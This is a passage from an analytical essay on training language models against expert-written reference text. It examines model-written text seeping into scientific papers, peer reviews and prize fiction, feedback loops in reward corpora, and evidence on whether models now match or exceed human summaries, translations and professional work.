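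*The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, the published version of the study, reports that a model trained on any quarter of the century could distinguish reviewed volumes from random ones almost as accurately in the other quarters as in its own. Poetry still drifted in a consistent direction, with new volumes slightly exaggerating features that had marked prestige in the recent past. Training a language model on a fixed reward produces a similar drift much faster.

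This result is more reassuring for a reward learned by contrasting two groups of texts than for imitation. If reviewed and obscure poets both gave up "thee" and "thou" at the same rate, the difference between the groups would stay the same. A classifier trained on old poems to tell the groups apart would still work on new ones, but a model fine-tuned on the old poems would write "thee".

In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. Slightly more than half (54.7%) of the variation that time could explain was better explained by an author's year of birth than by the year of publication. Much of the change in fiction therefore came from new authors replacing old ones, while individual novelists changed less. A model whose reference corpus stops at a certain date is roughly like a novelist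 whose style settled in middle age, as seems fairly normal for novelists.

### How much of the research literature models have touched

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed scientific vocabulary far more abruptly. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic. Using 15 million abstracts, they predicted each word's frequency in 2024 from its trend in 2021 and 2022, then compared the prediction with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The excess words were mostly about Covid in 2021 but nearly all stylistic in 2024.

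If the share of abstracts containing a word that chatbots overuse is 5 percentage points higher than expected, a chatbot probably edited at least 5% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues applied this reasoning to abstracts containing any word from a set, using one set of 291 rare words and another of ten common ones. They got 13.6% and 13.4%, so they estimated that chatbots edited at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The true figure must be higher, because a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

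Another method estimates the share of model text in recent papers. Researchers have a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then find the mix of original and rewritten abstracts whose word frequencies best match those of recent papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-3.5 for the rewriting. Liang and colleagues applied a related word-frequency method to 1.1 million papers and preprints from 2020 to September 2024, in a study that forms a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They found that model text grew fastest in computer science, with less sign of it in mathematics and the *Nature* journals. The method's weakness is that nobody knows which models and instructions scientists really use. Two such studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 gave estimates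 of 18% and 35%.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, take the excess-word method further. Let q be the share of papers that contain at least one marker word, p the share expected without chatbots, and β the share that a chatbot helped to write. With enough marker words, almost every chatbot-edited paper contains one, and then

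β ≈ (q − p) / (1 − p).

Applying this to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers gives 52% for 2024 and 89% for December 2025. For abstracts alone, the 2024 figure is 31%, more than twice the earlier minimum.

The formula is sensitive to p, the share predicted by extending the 2018–2022 trend. If 97% of papers contain a marker word and the trend predicts 80%, the estimate is 85%. If people had picked up some of these words themselves and the right prediction was 90%, the estimate would fall to 70%. Holzwarth and colleagues consider this effect small, and point out that over 70% of the researchers in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley reported using language models to help with writing.

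The 89% also counts a paper with one polished paragraph the same as one written entirely by a model. For random 255-word passages, the December 2025 figure was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Most papers now seem to contain some model text, but much of the wording is still human.

Stricter journals may have less LLM-assisted text. Kobak and colleagues estimated that it made up at least 7% of abstracts in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, compared with at least 25% in the open-access journal *Sensors*, but they warn that some authors may be better at deleting telltale words. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* found that abstracts became harder to read after October 2023, and that the decline was about the same in higher- and lower-impact journals. The decline was over three times as fast in abstracts from countries where English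 isn't the main language. Those abstracts had been about three points easier to read, a lead that would vanish in around 15 months at those rates.

### Who writes the reviews

Model text now also appears in peer reviews, which experts are supposed to write. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) describes a detector trained on real reviews from 2021 and machine-written ones, then applied to reviews from later years. According to the summary in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), the share it labelled machine-generated rose from almost nothing before 2022 to about 20% in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and about 12% at *Nature Communications*. The detector made no mistakes on the 2021 reviews, but it had been trained on them. Another detector, tested in *Gen-Review* (2025), flagged six ICLR reviews from 2019 to 2022, when hardly anyone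 could have used a chatbot to write one.

Detectors disagree most about reviews that a person drafted and a model polished. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026.

| Detector | Machine-generated | Machine-polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows how much of the text in these reviews is machine-generated. One detector labels about five times as many reviews fully machine-generated as the other does, but both detect some machine involvement in more than half of the reviews.

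Machine-written reviews also seem to carry less information about a paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) studied ICLR papers that had received both human and AI reviews. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71% of the time. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%, so part of the difference was noise. The organisers also read the human reviews before deciding, so agreement with the decision is an imperfect test.

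### Disputes over prize-winning fiction

Fiction has no equivalent of the PubMed counts, and most of the evidence comes from individual accusations. In May 2026 readers questioned "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, after the detection program Pangram rated it entirely machine-written. Nazir denied using AI. The prize's rules already required entrants to confirm they had written without AI assistance, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*.

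The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five regional winners and examined their notes, drafts and time-stamped files. It concluded that the winners had not used AI to write their stories (The Indian Express, *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review*, 2026). It regarded detectors as useful indicators that can't prove AI use on their own. Nazir then won the overall prize. The magazine *Granta* stopped publishing the winners, and the foundation moved the opening of the 2027 prize to January so that it could review its rules (The Indian Express, *AI scandal fallout*, 2026).

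According to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), a scientist at Pangram said its AI detector had flagged three of the five winners in 2026 and none from earlier years. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English, a serious fault in judging a prize open to the whole Commonwealth. The foundation had also seen drafts that the detector was not given.

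The Goncourt Academy made the opposite decision about a different book in September 2026, when it removed a novel by Thélyson Orélien from the longlist for France's leading literary prize. The Academy cited findings that the book was very probably largely the product of AI, as well as accusations of plagiarism. *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims*, in The Straits Times, reports that Orélien denied using AI and that his publisher could neither confirm nor refute the claims. Glorieux (2026) notes in *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations* that the novel was still in the running for several other major French prizes, so its eligibility differed between juries at the same time.

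The Caine Prize for African Writing investigated its 2026 winner, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, after an article in *The Atlantic* suggested that he had used AI. According to the prize's *Press* page, the investigation included interviews with the author, the judges and the original publisher, and an independent forensic examination of four drafts. It found no evidence of generative AI, and the trustees confirmed the award in November. From 2027, the prize will require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers and give judges guidance on raising concerns.

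The Week reports that Hachette withdrew a novel after Pangram rated it 78% machine-generated, and that *The New York Times* dropped a freelance reviewer who admitted using AI to write a book review. It also reports that Olga Tokarczuk, who won the Nobel Prize before ChatGPT was released, has said that language models are part of her creative process. A developer who selects books by laureates would include her later novels, which a model may have helped write, along with the ones that earned her the prize.

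Some literary prizes permit AI. Yu, in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, quotes the organisers of Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, who counted 491 of 2,107 entries in its latest round as partly AI-created and said three of the four general winners had used AI. One winner's disclosed use was apparently limited to inventing the name of a disease. Three French entrepreneurs announced a prize in October for fiction co-written with AI, but it had no jury at the time, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026).

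### How the loop works

Models trained on expert text help people write papers and stories. Referees and juries approve some of these, which then enter the reference corpus for the next model. This loop may also affect *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (August 2026), which rewards a model for writing peer reviews similar in meaning to human ones and calls this a "stable optimization target". If the human reviews include recent ones, a model may have written or polished many of them.

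Mixing model text into the corpus need not stop the model from approaching expert writing. In the earlier example, 30% of expert passages and 10% of the model's contained a semicolon. Suppose half of each new corpus comes from the latest model and half from experts whose writing hasn't changed. The first corpus has semicolons in 20% of its passages. A model that learns to match it uses them in 20% of its own passages, so the second corpus has 25%, and the third has 27.5%. The model still approaches the experts' 30%, but more slowly than it would with expert text alone.

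Errors in training are more dangerous. Let c be the model's share of the corpus, and suppose each round of training overshoots its target by b. The model's rate then settles where

rate = (1 − c) × expert rate + c × rate + b,

which gives

rate = expert rate + b / (1 − c).

With an overshoot of two percentage points, the semicolon rate ends up as follows.

| Share of the corpus written by the model | Final rate |
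|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the developer replaces the whole corpus each round and that nobody edits the model's text. Authors weaken the loop when they remove a model's excesses, but referees who like those excesses strengthen it, and the studies of LLM judges suggest that a referee who relies on a chatbot may well like them. A 2025 study by Latona and colleagues, cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), found that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and acceptance rates.

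Researchers have measured parts of this loop: how much model-written text appears in papers and reviews, and which texts LLM judges prefer. There is also evidence that papers are becoming more alike. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and colleagues found that the rates were nearly equal by 2025. But none of these researchers trained a model on the newer papers to see whether its prose drifted, so the last step remains a reasonable inference.

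RL-XAR could be using machine-written text as part of its quality target. When Li and colleagues describe their dataset of papers, they give no publication dates and mention no check for machine-written text. There is no problem if all the papers predate ChatGPT. If some are newer, the selection method could make the problem worse, because a language model picked the papers for the rubrics and may have favoured machine-written prose.

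### Freezing a corpus

The simplest protection is to use nothing published after November 2022. For a model that writes papers, the older style would be only slightly dated, because scientific prose was changing so slowly. The corpus also doesn't need to cover new subjects, because RL-XAR takes its subject matter from the paper that the model is completing. A developer could learn the rubrics from a few papers published before 2022 and train the model on this year's papers.

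The conventions in a frozen corpus would still become outdated. If conferences began to require a new section or a different kind of abstract, the corpus would contain no examples, and its rubrics might penalise authors for following the new rules.

A good cutoff date is harder to set for fiction, because it depends on which books a developer can afford. The most recent free books date from 1930, so the novels in Li and colleagues' corpus contain no chatbot text but are about a century old. Rubrics learned from them may still work if the marks of good fiction are as durable as those of prestigious poetry, but nobody has shown that they are. Imitation would work less well, because a model fine-tuned on these novels would learn the style of their period along with their craft.

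Licensed novels published up to 2022 would make a much better frozen corpus. Novelists change slowly, so the corpus would probably stay useful for a decade or more, but it would gradually fall behind as a new generation of authors replaced those whose work it contained.

### Refreshing it

A developer who keeps adding new papers keeps the corpus up to date with current conventions, but by the latest estimate almost nine in ten of those papers contain model text. Selecting papers with less model text narrows the corpus. Holzwarth and colleagues' 2025 estimate of the share containing it was 28% for papers with first authors in the UK and 85% for those with first authors in South Korea, so a filter based on marker words would mostly select by country. It would also keep papers whose authors are best at hiding a chatbot's help.

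Refreshing the target has a clearer benefit for fiction, because readers of new novels want contemporary voices and subjects. But the share of model text is unknown, and the Commonwealth and Goncourt disputes show how hard it is to determine even for a single work. A developer could limit the damage by adding new books slowly and keeping the old ones, which limits c and therefore the factor 1 / (1 − c).

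### Certifying human authors

A third option is to accept new text only with evidence that a person wrote it. Declarations are easy to obtain but are weak evidence. Holzwarth and colleagues note that many academic authors don't disclose their use of language models, and a 2026 study by He and Bu, listed in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), found that journals' AI policies had failed to curb that use.

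Drafts and time-stamped files are stronger evidence, but checking them is slow. The Caine Prize took a month to review one story, and the Commonwealth Foundation took about as long to review five. Checking at that pace would be impractical for a quality filter's millions of documents, but it is practical for RL-XAR, which learned its paper rubrics from 13 papers. A developer could commission that many papers from authors who agree to let someone record their drafts.

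Certification can also exclude people who write in unusual ways. Nazir told *The Observer* that a health condition makes long sessions at a desk difficult, so he dictates almost everything into his phone and edits lightly. A system that checks for a long trail of typed revisions would flag writers like him as suspect, while a determined cheat could have a model produce a convincing series of drafts.

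Even honest certification only establishes who wrote a text. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence that people have started to use words in speech that chatbots use often. If people also start to write this way, new text by certified human authors will bring some of the models' style into the corpus, and only text from before 2023 will be free of it.

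## What happens when models write as well as their references

Even an up-to-date reference corpus certified as human can stop being useful once the model writes about as well as the experts. Premise 4 also requires the target to give a useful direction at that point, which is doubtful for any method that decides in advance which text is better. *BridgeAlign* and RL-XAR do this by always labelling the human text the winner.

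### When the label is wrong

Suppose the labels always mark the expert's text as better, but skilled readers would prefer the model's text in 10% of pairs. One label in ten is then wrong, and training largely averages out the errors if they follow no pattern. If readers would prefer the model's text in half the pairs, the labels contain no information about quality. If they would prefer it in 80%, a reward fitted to the labels favours the worse text.

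Training can make a single trait worse well before the model writes as well as the experts overall. Suppose 60% of expert introductions state the paper's problem in the first paragraph, and the improved model does so in 80% of its own. The discriminator's formula, D = e / (e + m), gives 0.43 to an introduction that states the problem early and 0.67 to one that doesn't. Training would therefore teach the model to state the problem early less often, until its rate fell back to 60%.

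Searching for rubrics also goes wrong when the human sections are no longer better than the model's. Li and colleagues revise their instructions until the human section ranks higher, so their procedure rejects a rubric that correctly favours the model. The search then continues for something the experts do more often, which may be only a habit. No result of this procedure can count as evidence that the model has overtaken the experts.

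### Summaries

Models surpassed human reference summaries years before chatbots became popular. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. Hired labellers repeatedly chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

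The labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the labellers' choices won about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. Its summaries earned the top mark for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries.

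The posters set a low standard, since writing a Reddit post takes no skill in summarising. The labellers weren't professional editors either, although the researchers trained them closely and agreed with them about as often as with one another. During training, labellers could prefer either summary in a comparison, so the reward could keep improving the model after it had passed the references. If Stiennon and colleagues had always labelled the poster's summary as better, many of their labels would have contradicted the judgments of the people they hired.

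### Translations

Translators' work is a more demanding reference. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) asked in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* whether human translations are "gold or gilded". For each language direction, they took about 2,000 sentences from FLORES-200, a widely used collection of human translations. They then used two automatic metrics to score the human version and a model's version, without using either as the reference.

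On translations into English, GPT-4 outscored the human version on 79% of sentences by one metric and 54% by the other. On translations out of English, the figures were 49% and 38%. One of the weaker human translations rendered a Chinese sentence about Haiti's electoral council as "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" without explaining the abbreviation, which GPT-4 spelled out.

Xu and colleagues therefore stopped assuming that the human version was best. For each sentence, they scored the human translation and two machine translations, labelled the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest as rejected, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on those labels. The model matched or beat GPT-4, but mostly on the metrics they had used to choose its training labels. No people judged the comparison with the human translations.

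Later evidence suggests that such metrics are least reliable where the translations are best. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared smaller versions of both metrics with human ratings. Among the translations people had rated highest, the metrics' correlations with the ratings were only 0.07 and 0.17. These correlations are low partly because good translations get similar ratings. But when the metrics were used to pick the better of two translations, the picks matched people's choices only 57% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

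Human evaluation gives stronger evidence that models have caught up. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the main annual competition in machine translation, where professional annotators scored translations and marked their errors. The human references reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14. The organisers picked difficult source texts for several subject areas, so easy sentences don't explain the result.

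The result is weaker evidence about the best human translators. The organisers chose subject areas that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, and the English literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. A translator of prize-winning novels might still have done much better than the models.

The 2026 competition had no human references for ten language pairs. Kanojia and colleagues built substitutes by having seven models translate each document and using automatic metrics to choose the best version. About 145 of the 3,277 documents they first selected were in the wrong language. Of the 198 chosen as Belarusian, for example, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. The metrics had given fluent text in a related or neighbouring language higher scores than correct translations. The researchers noticed only when they ran a separate program to identify the language.

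Penalizing translations in the wrong language removed the error. People later rated the substitute references about as highly as translations from the strongest competing systems when the selected translation came from a leading model, but up to 17 points lower on a 100-point scale when it didn't. People no longer wrote the references, but they still influenced them, because Kanojia and colleagues used the previous year's human ratings to decide how to select translations.

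### Medicine and professional work

In medicine, OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) asked physicians to write ideal answers to health questions. Some worked from scratch, and others could start from answers that models had written. On average, the physicians improved on answers by models from September 2024 but not on answers by models from April 2025. A language model graded the answers against criteria that physicians had written, which avoids relying on a model's standard of good medicine. However, a long list of criteria may favour a thorough answer over the brief one that a busy doctor would give, and the criteria measure what an answer contains more than how well it reads.

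*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, compared models with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, editors and nurses. The professionals, who had an average of 14 years' experience, supplied tasks based on their own work, along with the finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other people from the same occupation compared the human and machine versions of 220 tasks without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

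The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, so the professionals' work won slightly more than half of the comparisons outright. In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Counting ties in the model's favor inflates its score. If a model and a professional were equally good and a fifth of comparisons ended in ties, the model would score 60%. But ties probably don't explain GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%. The professionals won the other 15.1% of comparisons, so about 70% would have to be ties for the model not to have won more often than they did. GPT-5.5 has probably overtaken the professionals on these tasks, though OpenAI designed the test and sells the model.

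The 2025 comparisons are weaker evidence about prose, because a professional's report can lose over a miscalculation or a missing attachment. The experts rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok most often for not following the instructions, and work by GPT-5 most often for its formatting. GPT-5 was particularly accurate, and Claude was better at layout.

These qualities can also move in opposite directions as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced business documents with better analysis than its predecessor's but worse presentation. On the firm's adaptation of the GDPval tasks, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6, which means the older model would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. A developer who checks only whether a model outperforms professionals would miss this decline. Patwardhan and colleagues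 anticipated the problem and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models.

None of these tests compares a model's writing with an acclaimed author's own work. In the fiction experiment where trained readers preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts, the competing human texts were imitations of such authors' work.

### Scores above the human level

The paper-writing scores that Li and colleagues report seem to include some of these overtakings, since several models score above the human authors' 10.

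| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| RL-XAR | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| Claude 4.8 Opus | 9.1 | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.1 |

Eight of the ten models tested beat the human authors on the second set of rubrics. Only RL-XAR beat them on the first set, which it had been trained on.

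One explanation is that the models really write better on the second rubrics' criteria. This is plausible because published sections can have flaws. The human sections averaged only 5.0 out of 10 when Li and colleagues learned the first rubrics. If the human sections scored similarly on the second rubrics and the rescaling is proportional, GPT-5.6's 11.5 would correspond to 5.75 out of 10, a believable lead.

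The other explanation is that the rubrics don't measure what the models' sections lack. The optimiser learned the second set by comparing experts' sections with those RL-XAR wrote after one round of training, so the set concentrates on that model's faults. If the first round had made the model too vague, for example, a rubric that rewarded specific detail would favour the experts over it. A model that included more detail than the experts would then score higher than they did, even if its section was no better.

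The untrained Qwen model's results make this second explanation more likely. On the second rubrics, it outscored the human authors and matched the fully trained RL-XAR model's average score. Yet Li and colleagues clearly preferred RL-XAR in their blind comparison of the two models. They knew which faults to look for, but the rubric scores still didn't reflect a difference that they found easy to see.

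GPT-5.6 also judged the sections, including its own, and gave itself the highest score on the second set of rubrics. Self-preference can't explain the whole pattern, because it scored Muse Spark almost as high as itself, and it scored Claude 5.5 Opus higher than itself on the first and third sets.

No model scores above 9.6 on the third set of rubrics. The optimiser could therefore still find criteria on which the human authors outscored every model tested, including those that had beaten them on the second set. This is evidence that the models had not overtaken the authors in general.

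But this doesn't show that the human sections are better overall. The optimiser was searching for criteria that favoured them, and might have found some even if readers were evenly divided. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 name each model's main failing from its scores. For RL-XAR, it listed "no clear weakness", apart from trailing on the rubrics built to expose the model's faults. The remaining gap of 0.4 may come from a real fault that no one has described yet, or from the search itself.

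### When the search finds no gap

RL-XAR stops when rubric learning can no longer find a gap between the model's texts and the experts'. This means that one optimiser, working with one judge and a small set of texts, has failed to write instructions that favour the experts. This result is useful, especially after several attempts with strong models, because it rules out the faults that such a search finds easily.

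The cause could be that the model has caught up, the judge is too weak, the difference is hard to express in a short list of criteria, or the optimiser is poor. Muse Spark 1.1 did so badly as the optimiser that the rule might have ended the process before any training.

The search can also miss rare faults because it relies on average scores. WMT (2026) warns that general tests sometimes fail to separate machine translations from human ones, while serious errors remain "hidden in the average". Suppose one machine-written abstract in 20 makes a false claim about the paper. A sample of 20 abstracts would contain no such error about 36% of the time, and a single error might barely change the average.

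A developer could learn more by running the optimiser twice, once to find criteria that favour the experts and once to find criteria that favour the model. If both searches failed, the texts would be about equal by that judge's assessment. If only the second succeeded, the judge would be favouring the model, but it could be wrong, since LLM judges often prefer machine prose.

### Whether expert text can lead past the experts

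Training on expert text doesn't have to stop at expert level, because a rubric can state a principle that the experts follow imperfectly. One criterion in the first learned set gives full marks when every sentence serves the section's argument. Few published introductions meet that standard, but training could push a model toward meeting it every time. The rubric doesn't compare the model's section with the original during training, so the reward keeps rising after the model passes the author's score.

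Training could also teach a model to combine strengths that rarely occur together in expert writing. Suppose clear structure, precise wording and a well-judged example each appear in 60% of expert passages, independently of one another. Then only about 22% of the passages have all three. If a rubric gives marks for each, a model would earn the highest reward by including all three in every passage.

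An up-to-date discriminator would hold the model back in the same situation. If 90% of the model's passages had all three strengths, a discriminator that recognised the combination would give those passages a D of only 0.19, because such consistent quality would be a sign of machine writing. Rubrics have an advantage here over training a model to pass for an expert.

The objection is that a principle learned from the gap between two texts may not hold beyond them. Suppose an expert's abstract contains two technical details and the model's contains eight. The comparison suggests that eight is too many, but it doesn't show whether none would be better than two. A model rewarded for omission could keep cutting until readers miss what was removed. Developers can catch this mistake by comparing the model's text with the expert's, but only until the model surpasses the expert, because the corpus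 contains no better text to compare it with after that.

Some writers' strengths may not combine. A model rewarded for both Wallace's long sentences and a plain-language editor's short ones might write prose that appeals to neither Wallace's readers nor the editor's.

The results in summarisation and translation don't settle the matter, because the researchers let either the model's text or the reference win, as judged by people in summarisation and by automatic metrics in translation. RL-XAR could also let either text win, but it would then depend on the judges whose preference for machine prose led Li and colleagues to fix the labels. Fixed labels protect a weak model from a biased judge but mislead a strong one, so a developer needs to know which text is better to decide when to drop them.

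### An experiment that could decide it

The most direct test is to have experts compare the model's text with the human originals. Researchers in the same field would read a paper with one section removed, then compare the published section with a machine-written one of similar length, without knowing which is which. They should not have written the paper or developed the method. The papers should predate ChatGPT and should not have been used in training or rubric learning. Trained writers could compare passages of fiction in the same way.

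Several judges should read each pair, and the order of the two versions should vary. Judges should be able to declare a tie, and ties should be counted separately from wins. Judges should also guess which version a person wrote, but only after choosing the better one. In the GDPval study, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but warned that graders may still have recognised some systems, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The guesses would show whether judges who recognised the machine's text judged it differently.

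About 200 pairs would usually be enough to detect a 60–40 preference, while a 55–45 preference would take nearly 800. If a careful comparison takes an hour, 800 pairs would take 800 hours, so a first study could concentrate on the sections where GPT-5.6 outscored the human author on the second rubrics.

The judges' reasons matter as much as their votes. If they preferred GPT-5.6's sections for reasons that matched the rubric, the scores above 10 would reflect better writing. If they preferred the human sections because of something the rubric left out, such as misleading emphasis or an argument that doesn't develop in GPT-5.6's sections, their reasons could be used to write new criteria.

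To test whether a model can learn from expert text to write better than experts, the judges would also compare the originals with the model's versions from successive stages of training, including several after the rubric score had passed the human level. If the model's win rate kept rising beyond 50%, the principles it learned from expert text would have made it better than the experts. If the win rate levelled off or fell while the rubric score kept rising, the developer would know roughly where the expert text had stopped being a useful guide.
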